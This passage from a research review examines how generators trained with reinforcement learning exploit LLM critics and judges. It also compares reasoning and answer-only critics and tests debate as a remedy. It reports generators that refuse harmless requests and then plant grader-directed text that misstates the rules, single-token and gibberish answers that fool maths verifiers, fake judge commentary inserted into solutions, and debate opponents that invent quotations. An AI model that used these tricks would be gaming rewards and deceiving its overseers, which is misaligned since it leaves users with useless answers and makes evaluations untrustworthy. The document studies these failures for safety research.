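The generators trained by the reasoning critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters also came close to the top score from their critics, but this time GPT-OSS-120B's scores for them rose too and stayed high. By that measure, the 4-billion reasoning critic trained better generators than a non-reasoning critic with 14 billion parameters. Generators trained by the smallest reasoning critic, with 1.7 billion, reached a higher peak quality than those trained by its non-reasoning counterpart and exploited their critic less severely, but their quality still declined.

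Liu and colleagues then varied how the critics learned and how much they reasoned:

| Critic | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose and stayed high |
| 8B, reasoning, 982 tokens on average | 89.3 | Rose and stayed high |
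| 8B, reasoning, 200 tokens on average | 86.0 | Better than with 43 tokens, worse than with 982 |
| 8B, reasoning, 43 tokens on average | 79.9 | Worst of the three reasoning lengths |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Stayed low while the critic's scores rose |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Stayed low while the critic's scores rose |

A critic's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers poorly predicts how well it trains generators. The 14-billion-parameter critic that used rubrics GPT-OSS-120B had written for each request had the highest agreement in the table, but generators exploited it like any other non-reasoning critic. The 4-billion reasoning critic agreed less with GPT-OSS-120B than either 14-billion critic, yet its generators scored far better. Two of the 8-billion critics had the same agreement, 85.99, and the one that had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning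 produced better generators.

The critics in the table differ in training data as well as reasoning length, which makes the effect of length harder to interpret. To make critics that reason less, Liu and colleagues lowered GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning setting and trained new critics on the shorter reasoning it produced. They kept only the examples that GPT-OSS-120B scored the same as it had at its highest setting. This left about 125,000 examples for the briefest critic, a quarter fewer than for the most thorough one, and they were probably the easier examples. Some of the briefest critic's weakness may therefore come from its training data.

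Reasoning alone was not enough to prevent exploitation. Critics that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, were as easy to exploit as non-reasoning critics. An off-the-shelf Qwen3 4B critic, which reasoned but was not trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, produced only small improvements as scored by GPT-OSS-120B. In an experiment on story writing, however, non-reasoning critics did better than reasoning ones.

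### Why the reference model's scores rose

GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then unexpectedly began rising much faster, as if a new behavior had suddenly emerged in the generators.

Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama generator trained by the 4-billion-parameter reasoning critic and found the same strategy throughout. The generator refused harmless requests, then added text aimed at the grader that misrepresented the rules and praised the refusal. GPT-OSS-120B scored these answers highly, even though they are useless to a user.

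GPT-OSS-120B's developers had trained it to resist instructions planted in the text it reads, and its grading prompt told it to look for answers designed to win high scores and rate them very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote that prompt several times, including with rules against this particular strategy, but the model still failed to detect the deception. In one judgement they reproduce, GPT-OSS-120B repeats the generator's false claims in its reasoning, finds nothing adversarial and gives the answer a 9.

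So the high scores reflect a failure of the reference standard and don't show that the reasoning critics resisted exploitation. The non-reasoning critics look worse partly because the tricks that worked on them didn't work on GPT-OSS-120B, so it could detect the exploitation.

The likely explanation is that critics trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning picked up some of its weaknesses too, so a generator trained against such a critic was indirectly trained against the reference model. This would explain why distillation mattered so much, because critics trained without it had weaknesses of their own, and tricks that exploited those didn't transfer to the reference model. It would also mean that longer reasoning improved the results partly by making the critic copy the reference model more closely, including its flaws.

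Liu and colleagues interpret the distillation result differently, suggesting that supervising a critic's reasoning may work better than supervising only its scores. Both interpretations could be true, since the slow gains before the jump may have been real improvements and reasoning critics may have allowed more of them. Deciding between the interpretations would require a reference standard not used to train the critics, such as human grades.

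### Deceiving critics far stronger than the generator

One judge with no part in the training was also fooled. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Liu and colleagues entered the Llama generator trained by the 4-billion reasoning critic, and a second Llama generator trained by an 8-billion reasoning critic that compares answers in pairs:

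| Model | Creative writing (250 requests) | Hard prompts (500 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by the pairwise critic | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by the scoring critic | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 thus came close to o3 in creative writing and ranked well above the judge's own answers. The first generator's strategy was much less effective on the hard prompts, which include software and maths problems.

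Training with the pairwise critic produced a generator that did well on both. Each answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the other answers in its group. A group of eight answers requires 28 comparisons, and training took about six times as long as with a scoring critic. The generator also praised its own answers and planted misleading text, but it misled GPT-4.1 about what the user had asked for, so that a competing honest answer seemed to fall short. The scores in the table are corrected for style. Without that correction, this generator beat the baseline in 99.2% of creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of hard-prompt comparisons.

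On the hard prompts, the benchmark's instructions tell the judge to write its own answer first and compare both candidates with it. GPT-4.1 therefore had to do some reasoning before each verdict, but it was still exploited.

These results are a serious problem for the idea that a sufficiently capable critic is safe from a weak generator. GPT-OSS-120B has about 15 times as many parameters as the generator, although it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only some of them at a time. In Su's experiment, a 4-billion-parameter generator exploited GPT-4o, but GPT-4o supplied the reward. Here, neither GPT-OSS-120B nor GPT-4.1 ever rewarded the generator. The first generator trained against a critic half its size, and what it learned carried over to much stronger models, one of which also had different instructions and made a different kind of judgement.

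The pressure explanation fits this better than the gap explanation. The generator produced more than a million scored answers during training, and it only had to hit on a successful trick often enough for GRPO to reinforce it. It didn't have to understand or outthink its critics. A strong critic that judges each answer separately has no comparable chance to learn from its mistakes.

It is uncertain how easily this happens. The generators that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard-V2, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. The high benchmark scores therefore come from one starting model and two training runs. These runs show that a generator can exploit a much more capable critic, but not how often this happens.

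### Accuracy and robustness on fixed tests

Reasoning makes critics more accurate on ordinary tests. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, and its accuracy on the most difficult conversations rose from 60% to 79%. Reasoning took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50%, worse than guessing, on the difficult conversations and on safety questions.

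They also tried to mislead the 4-billion-parameter judge. When they had another model pad out the worse answer, the judge's consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. Reasoning also helped on average when they swapped the order of the answers or added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them. But the experimenters chose these manipulations in advance, so a judge that withstands them may still have weaknesses that only a generator in training would find.

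Tests with meaningless answers are closer to exploitation, because generators have produced such answers on their own during training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when a generator's training collapsed and it began to answer with phrases such as "Solution". They then tested ten such phrases and symbols on a range of critics that were given the correct answer for comparison. On one set of general questions, GPT-4o accepted them as correct 10.4% of the time on average, and o1, a reasoning model, only 0.9%. But on another set, o1 accepted "Thought process:" on 10.8% of questions.

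The two models differ in more than reasoning, so this comparison is only suggestive. Zhao and colleagues found that asking ordinary models to reason step by step before judging didn't reliably protect them, and sometimes made them more vulnerable. Majority voting over several judgements was no more reliable.

The results in *From Accuracy to Robustness* allow a closer comparison. Its researchers tested 13 kinds of worthless answer on maths critics of several sizes. Averaging the success rates of the six kinds that they present as representative gives:

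| Critic's size | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 32.9% | 18.4% |
| 7 billion | 4.9% | 30.9% | 14.9% |
| 14 billion | 3.4% | n/a | 2.4% |
| 32 billion | 4.2% | n/a | 2.3% |

All of these critics wrote some reasoning before the verdict, but the DeepSeek models wrote much more. Each DeepSeek model was harder to fool than the family it was made from, which was Qwen2.5-Math for the two smaller models and ordinary Qwen2.5 for the two larger ones. If this difference in origin is ignored, long reasoning seems to make small critics easier to fool and large ones harder. The averages show no sign that longer reasoning is harmful in itself, though they cover only six kinds of answer, and DeepSeek's training changed more than the length of the reasoning.

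The researchers viewed reasoning less favorably because they found that critics that write out their reasoning before judging were far easier to fool than xVerify, which gives its verdict directly. They suggest that an attacker can steer written reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning about the Llama generator's refusals looks like an example. But xVerify was also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

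Critics can resist such answers without reasoning. Lyu and colleagues audited Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8-27B with the same prompt and settings, with reasoning switched off. Qwen3.6 was easy to fool with a lone "{", but each of their 14 tricks fooled Qwen3.8-27B on at most 1.5% of problems.

### Reasoning critics in maths training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* also includes training runs in which a 7-billion-parameter generator worked on maths problems with known answers. A program checked each answer first, and the model critic judged only those the program rejected. GPT-4o served as the reference standard.

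With a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning critic, the reward rose sharply after about 450 training iterations, while GPT-4o's assessment eventually dropped steeply. The generator had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. With a 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify as the critic, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. The untuned version of the reasoning critic also caused no visible problems and produced the best generator, which averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when the program was the only checker.

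The researchers suspected that their generators were too weak to exploit the untuned critic, which is a version of the gap explanation. But Lyu and colleagues' generator, about a fifth of the size, did exploit that critic once, after their fine-tuning had made it produce more of the outputs that the critic misjudges. How often a generator produces such outputs therefore seems to matter more here than how capable it is.

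Generators exploited every non-reasoning critic in the results of Liu and colleagues, but not the non-reasoning xVerify in these maths results. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Comparing a final answer with a key is a narrow job for which a small specialized model can be very reliable, and it leaves a generator few ways to sway the result. Judging an essay or a piece of advice is open-ended, so a critic has to interpret both the request and the answer, and it can misread either.

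### Longer reasoning against deliberate attacks

Research has also tested whether longer reasoning helps language models in general resist attacks. Most of it concerns attempts to make a model break its instructions, so it applies to critics only by analogy. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives initial evidence that reasoning models become harder to attack when they reason for longer, whereas making models larger had brought little improvement. The paper also reports several kinds of attack that longer reasoning didn't help against.

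Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the attacker could, longer reasoning made the models consistently less robust. A generator in training normally sees only the critic's score, so the critic should get the benefit. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the generator needed only the scores to exploit the critic.

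*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that reasoning mainly adds to robustness a model already has. The researchers tested models that interpret images on pictures altered to mislead them. Longer reasoning made one model only slightly more robust until they strengthened the part that processes the image, and then it helped significantly. If critics behave the same way, a developer can't expect longer reasoning to correct a critic that misreads the answer. Training against planted instructions is one way to provide the initial robustness, but GPT-OSS-120B had received such training and was reasoning at its highest setting when the Llama generator deceived it.

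## Why a more accurate critic can give a worse training signal

Developers usually choose a critic by testing the candidates on a fixed set of answers and taking the most accurate one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found that, in their experiments with short stories, the most accurate critics usually did not train the best generators.

### Training on pairs of stories

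The experiments used pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and the story with more votes counted as the better one. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 such pairs to name the better story without reasoning first, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. This model was the reference standard, and it also labelled about 21,800 pairs to train smaller Qwen3 critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

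There were two critics at each size. The answer-only critic learned to output "A" or "B" by imitating the reference model's verdicts. The reasoning critic wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It was trained with GRPO, which rewarded it for matching the reference model's verdict, regardless of its reasoning.

These critics then trained Qwen3 generators with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using a method called *online direct preference optimization* (online DPO):

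1. The generator writes two stories for each prompt.
2. The critic compares them twice, once in each order. If its two verdicts cancel out, the pair is dropped.
3. The algorithm makes the preferred story more probable relative to the rejected one.
4. The updated generator writes the next pairs.

Step 4 makes the method "online", since ordinary DPO can keep reusing a fixed set of pairs. The update in step 3 minimizes −log σ(βΔ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and Δ is the change in the preferred story's log-probability since the start of training minus the same change for the rejected story. A smaller β lets the generator move further from its starting point.

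Training ran for about 460 steps. The researchers saved a sample of stories every 10 steps and computed Elo ratings from the reference model's comparisons of these samples.

### Reasoning critics were more accurate but trained worse generators

On pairs of stories written by people, the reasoning critics agreed with the reference model more often than the answer-only critics did, at every size. In training, the order mostly reversed:

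| Generator | Critic | Lead of the answer-only critic's generator at its peak, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the answer-only critic produced the higher-rated generator in seven of the eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, which means that generator's story would win about 67% of comparisons judged by the reference model. The generators trained with reasoning critics also fell further after their peaks, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only critics.

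With 4 billion parameters in both the generator and the reasoning critic, the decline looks like ordinary exploitation. Between steps 320 and 460, the generator's rating from its own critic rose from about 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference model fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions can be compared.)

Raychev and colleagues also saved one reasoning critic at several points in its training. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300. When they trained generators with these versions, the step-250 critic produced a better generator than the more accurate step-300 critic did.

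Each setting was run only once, and the intervals in the table cover only uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. Three of these intervals include zero. The experiment also doesn't establish that reasoning itself caused the harm, because the two kinds of critic were trained by different methods.

### Larger critics and larger generators

Making answer-only critics larger kept helping even when they were already bigger than the generator. A generator with 4 billion parameters reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a critic of its own size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter critic and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Larger reasoning critics also helped overall, but less steadily, with peaks of 1,507 for the 8-billion-parameter critic and 1,451 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

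The results for larger generators bear more directly on the gap explanation. Under the 4-billion-parameter reasoning critic, the 0.6- and 1.7-billion generators peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion generator at about step 320, and the 8-billion generator at about step 130. This is the order the gap explanation predicts. The 8-billion generator is also twice the critic's size, a case that Wang's crossed experiment with maths critics hardly tested.

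But the same 8-billion-parameter generator didn't peak until step 450 under a 4-billion-parameter answer-only critic. The size gap was identical, so it can't be the whole explanation. At most, a larger generator exploits some kinds of critic sooner.

Even that is uncertain, because the larger generator may have moved further with each step, and the surviving KL records are too heavily processed to compare the generators at equal KL divergence. The ratings are also noisy. In one run the rating changed by 128 points within 10 steps, so the step at which a single run peaks is weak evidence. The 8-billion-parameter generator still reached a higher peak than the smaller ones, so its early decline is a reason to stop training sooner rather than to prefer a smaller generator.

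### Whether the reference model was right

All of these ratings come from an answer-only Qwen3 model, and the critics that did best were answer-only Qwen3 models trained to copy it. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned critics may fall back on the preferences of their original models when they judge unfamiliar stories. If the reference model and the answer-only critics fall back on the same preferences, they would agree without being right about quality. The experiment doesn't test whether this happens.

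When both models had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the generator trained with the answer-only critic, at its peak, began with the same line. A judge that sees only two stories at a time can't detect this repetition, so a generator could get a high rating even if it had learned just one successful template.

The researchers also used a different judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, to compare stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the story from the generator trained with the answer-only critic in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5% (interval 41.7% to 63.1%). The count was 17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter critics and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter critics.

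They reasonably call this check inconclusive, but it does suggest that the reference model exaggerates the advantage. The Elo leads in these two settings, 135 and 269 points, correspond to win rates of about 69% and 82%, while the second judge's rates were 42.5% and 62.5%. The samples are small and the leads uncertain, so the difference could still be partly chance. The second judge was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so neither check used a human judge or a model from another family.

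The evidence is therefore stronger for the finding that accuracy on fixed pairs didn't predict the reference model's later ratings than for the claim that answer-only critics train better writers.

### Why a fixed test misses the errors that matter

A fixed test weights a critic's mistakes by how common they are in the test, but training the generator changes how common they are. Suppose critic A judges 97% of ordinary answers correctly but accepts answers that use a certain trick 60% of the time, while critic B judges 93% of ordinary answers correctly and never accepts the trick. If one test answer in a thousand uses the trick, A's accuracy is 96.9% and B's is 93.0%, so A looks better.

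Now a generator trains on hard questions, where the critic accepts few ordinary answers. A accepts the trick more often than an honest attempt, so the trick spreads. Once it makes up 90% of the answers, A is right only 46% of the time. B gives the trick no reward, so it stays rare. Neither critic has changed. The test measured both correctly, but on a set of answers that was no longer representative once the generator had trained on A's verdicts.

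Even two critics with the same accuracy on the generator's current answers can train it differently. In DPO, a wrong verdict replaces the loss −log σ(βΔ) with −log σ(−βΔ). The gradient is the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and the gradients of these two losses differ by

β[σ(βΔ) + σ(−βΔ)]∇Δ = β∇Δ,

because σ(u) and σ(−u) always add up to 1. The damage done by a mistake therefore depends on ∇Δ, which is determined by how the two stories differ. Mistakes that all favor the same opening line add up, while random ones largely cancel, but accuracy counts both equally. Raychev and colleagues give this derivation as a possible explanation for their results, but they lack the data to check it.

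The rule that drops pairs with conflicting verdicts removes from training the kinds of story on which a critic contradicts itself. Two critics can therefore differ in which stories the generator learns from, as well as in how they label them.

### A maths critic that became more accurate and easier to exploit

*From Accuracy to Robustness* shows the same mismatch on maths problems with known answers, where there is much less doubt about the reference standard. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning critic on about 20,000 of its own judgements, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o. They tested it on answers that a simpler program had not marked as correct. *Precision*, the share of accepted answers that were right, rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and *recall*, the share of right answers that it accepted, rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

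In the training runs described earlier, the generator exploited the fine-tuned critic but not the untuned one. Generators also exploited the fine-tuned critic on two other sets of questions, though the researchers didn't try the untuned one there. On a second maths set, the generator trained with the fine-tuned critic averaged 55.5% on the benchmarks, compared with 58.7% when the program was the only checker. On science questions, the generator's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, fell from 36.4% before training to 35.9%. Training with the program alone raised it to 41.4%.

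The prompts may explain part of the difference between the fine-tuned critic and the untuned one. The untuned critic's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The fine-tuned critic's prompt included the original question but not that instruction, and the exploits were single symbols and gibberish. But a later comparison by Lyu and colleagues supports the view that fine-tuning itself made the critic easier to exploit, since it found that the critic accepted a lone "{" much more often after fine-tuning.

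Higher accuracy doesn't always make the training signal worse. Another fine-tuned critic in the same study, general-verifier, was far more accurate, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86. The researchers report no exploitation of it, and the generators trained with it scored 60.6% on the second maths set and 45.0% on GPQA-Diamond, the best results in both comparisons.

A fixed test of known tricks would not have predicted all of these results either. When the researchers gave the critics gibberish directly, the fine-tuned critic accepted it less often than the untuned one (10.6% against 20.8%), yet gibberish was one of the two tricks that worked on the fine-tuned critic in training. General-verifier accepted 18.1%. Such a test measures only how readily a critic accepts a trick, which is half of what Lyu and colleagues call exposure.

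### When accuracy is still informative

Accuracy is most useful for ruling out bad critics. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares critics' scores on its reward-model benchmark with the results of training. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but critics scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good generators. Even for critics with top scores, results dropped significantly when the critic and the generator came from different starting models.

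It also matters whose answers the critic is tested on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) separates accuracy on the generator's own answers from accuracy on other models' answers. In the maths experiment, Wang measured AUC on answers from the generator that was about to be trained, and it roughly predicted how far exploitation would go. The story critics' accuracy was measured on stories written by people, which are further from what the generators wrote.

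The same paper also studies the variance of the critic's scores. A critic can rank every answer correctly but score them so similarly that the training signal is weak, at least in methods that don't rescale the scores. This would slow training, which is a different problem from the critic being easy to exploit.

A developer could also judge a critic by its worst results instead of its average. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that such pessimistic evaluations better predict performance after training. This makes sense if training leads the generator to exploit the critic's weaknesses, because a single bad category can then matter more than many good ones.

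### Why two studies of reasoning critics disagree

Liu and colleagues found that reasoning critics trained the better generators, as judged by GPT-OSS-120B, but the story experiment found the opposite. Differences in how the reasoning critics learned explain part of the disagreement. Liu's reasoning critics succeeded only when they had first imitated GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. In the story experiment, all the fine-tuned reasoning critics that trained generators had learned from verdicts alone, so their poor results match those of Liu's critics that skipped the imitation.

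There is independent evidence that training on verdicts alone can damage a critic's reasoning. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people list their reasons for preferring one answer, then measured how many of those reasons a critic also gave. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the right answer, but o3 checked the length, while o3-mini credited that answer for a heading saying the advertisements were within the limit. A generator could easily learn to exploit a critic that accepts such claims.

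When Wang and colleagues trained a critic on verdicts alone, the share of human reasons that it also gave fell from 25% to 21%. The share rose to 37% in a second critic that was also rewarded for giving those reasons, although both critics earned nearly the same reward for correct verdicts during training. In the critic trained on verdicts alone, the share of stated reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

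A generator trained with the critic that had also learned from human reasons scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, against 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only critic. This is consistent with the idea that bad reasoning makes a critic worse to train with. However, the critic that learned from reasons was also more accurate on fixed tests, which could explain the higher score instead. A high score on Arena-Hard-V2 is also weak evidence of good writing, because Liu's deceptive generators did so well on the same benchmark.

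None of this explains why the answer-only critics succeeded in the story experiment. They also learned from verdicts alone, and generators exploited every critic trained that way in Liu's experiments. The story critics compared pairs, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because Liu's non-reasoning pairwise critic failed too.

One possible reason is that the story experiment put less pressure on its critics. Its generators wrote about 177,000 stories in 460 steps, while Liu's wrote more than a million answers. Several of the story generators with answer-only critics were at or near their best when training ended. In a separate test with an answer-only critic, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 let the generator move much further and raised its peak reference rating from 357 to 1,122. That critic was therefore probably still far from its limit. With longer training, the answer-only critics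 might have failed as well.

Another possibility is that both studies mostly measured how closely a critic resembled its reference model. Liu's best critics had copied the reference model's reasoning. The best story critics shared their reference model's family, answer-only format and training method. A generator that learns to score well with such a critic will also tend to score well with the reference model, either by writing well or by exploiting a weakness the two models share. Inspection of the answers in Liu's study showed that the generator was exploiting a shared weakness. It is not known which explanation applies to the story experiment, although the repeated opening line also suggests a shared weakness.

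The story experiment couldn't have copied Liu's recipe exactly, because its reference model wrote no reasoning to imitate. Raychev and colleagues did train a 4-billion-parameter critic to imitate reasoning from an ordinary Qwen3-32B. It reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for GRPO, and they didn't use it to train a generator. Accuracy predicted the other results poorly, so the lower score doesn't show that the imitation critic would have failed at training a generator. A better comparison would train generators with all three kinds of critic for equally long, then have people and judges from other model families grade the stories.

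## Adding a trained opponent to help a weaker judge

A critic that can't find the flaws in an answer by itself might do better with help from a model as capable as the generator. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models on a game in which two of them take turns making short statements and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. An earlier test with language models, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), used questions about short stories that the judge could read only through quotes chosen by the debaters. Debate could help there simply by showing the judge more of the story. In the newer experiments, the judge sees the whole problem and answer, so debate can help only by making the answer easier to check.

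In debate papers, the "critic" is the model that raises objections. In this section, that model is the *opponent*, and the *judge* is the model that sets the reward with its verdict and that a generator may learn to exploit.

### Two players and a frozen judge

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment at Google DeepMind, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both generator and opponent, with different prompts, and the smaller Flash Lite was the frozen judge. One round of the game goes like this:

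1. The generator reads a competition-style maths problem, reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The opponent reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. In a longer version of the game, the generator then writes a rebuttal.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether the final answer in the original solution is correct. It does this eight times independently.
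5. The generator's reward is r, the share of votes in its favor, and the opponent's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favor the generator, it gets 0.75 and the opponent 0.25.

The training algorithm picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it, plays each one through to a verdict, and reinforces the versions that received higher rewards. In the two-turn game, about half of the training improves solutions and half improves critiques.

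In Kenton and colleagues' plan, the developer uses only the generator's first turn after training. The opponent may even lie, as long as its pressure on the generator produces better solutions.

The true answers played no part in the rewards, but they allowed the researchers to measure the judge. They used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

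MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means the judge's verdicts are all correct, and 0 means they have no relation to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 6 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.69. If the generator learns to make the judge accept 69 right answers and 24 wrong ones, approvals rise from 69 to 93 but the MCC falls to 0.33. The MCC also falls when an opponent persuades the judge to reject right answers. If the judge accepts only 35 right answers and 1 wrong one, the MCC is 0.45.

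### What the opponent changed

When the judge worked alone, the generator's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The generator's accuracy rose at first and then declined. The generator exploited the judge mainly by inserting commentary in the voice of the judge or of an opponent. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

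In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile during the day and a secretary types from the top. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the rest. The generator answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The correct total is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. The generator's solution included invented remarks in which an opponent found no flaws and a judge called the reasoning easy to follow, and the real judge accepted the solution.

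Such tricks don't depend on the problem, so they also work on new ones. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the generator rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, while the generator rewarded by the judge showed a smaller drop. The researchers conclude that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning maths. If so, exploitation that works on even a few problems could affect behavior on many others.

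With an opponent, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy leveled off instead of declining. Its peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of an answer key. This percentage is imprecise, because it divides one small difference by another. The published intervals for the three accuracies are compatible with anything from roughly 17% to 79%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The result for true answers also comes from a single run.

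The lasting accuracy is more useful than the two extra points at the peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that needs the right stopping point is hard to use.

Some of this stability might come from weaker optimization, though. The learning rate in debate was a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the solutions, so the generator was optimized less over the same number of steps. That doesn't explain the higher peak as naturally. A run with the judge alone at the lower learning rate would show how much the learning rate contributes.

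Two simpler remedies made exploitation worse. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions sped up exploitation, because its preference depended on things other than correctness. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and eventually led to more severe exploitation than in the baseline.

### A weaker judge and an extra turn

To see how debate works with a less capable judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off Flash Lite's hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. These restrictions made the judge unlikely to solve the problems by itself. The researchers present the results as curves, which show this pattern:

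| Judge | No opponent | Critique | Critique and rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Exploited | MCC stable for much longer | No better than critique alone |
| Weakened | Exploited very quickly | Much less robust than the standard judge with a critique | Accuracy nearly matches the standard judge with a critique |

The weakened judge was easier to exploit, but the rebuttal made up for most of the loss. With the rebuttal, its MCC started lower than the standard judge's with a critique alone, but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline matters more than the starting level. This fits Plesner and colleagues' finding that training tolerates errors the generator can't learn to exploit.

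Because only the judge changed, the faster exploitation could be explained by either the wider capability gap or the judge's own weakness. Training a weaker generator against the weakened judge would help separate these explanations. The gap in the main experiment was also modest, since the generator's peak accuracy with the standard judge alone was about six points above the judge's own 66.7%.

This result is better evidence about test-time reasoning than the comparison by Liu and colleagues, whose reasoning and non-reasoning critics were trained differently, which could explain some of the difference between them. Here the judge's weights stayed the same, and removing most of its reasoning still made it easier to exploit. But the standard judge, which could reason at length, also failed without an opponent to help it.

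The debates with the weakened judge were poorly argued. The opponent mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The generator's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, and the solutions improved. Rebuttals may have helped by exposing false quotations, which a judge limited to 50 words might not check for itself.

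### When the opponent exploits the judge

The rewards give the opponent a strong reason to mislead the judge. If 75% of solutions are correct and the judge is never wrong, the opponent's average reward is 0.25, and it can earn more only by getting correct solutions rejected. The opponent also has the advantage of replying second, so it can adapt its critique to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will withstand any critique.

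In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the opponent soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. The generator's accuracy collapsed. When the judge rejects every solution to a problem, they all earn the same reward, so the reward gives the generator no information about which ones were right. The researchers think this collapse is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

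They remedied this by limiting the opponent to 50 to 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. This kept the game balanced, but the opponent may lack the space to explain a subtle error, so the judge could miss it. Short critiques can still work. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the generator minimized an expression by using a boundary value, and the opponent pointed out that the value could never occur. The judge checked this at length and rejected the solution. With a 150-word limit, the opponent became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though the generator's accuracy held up.

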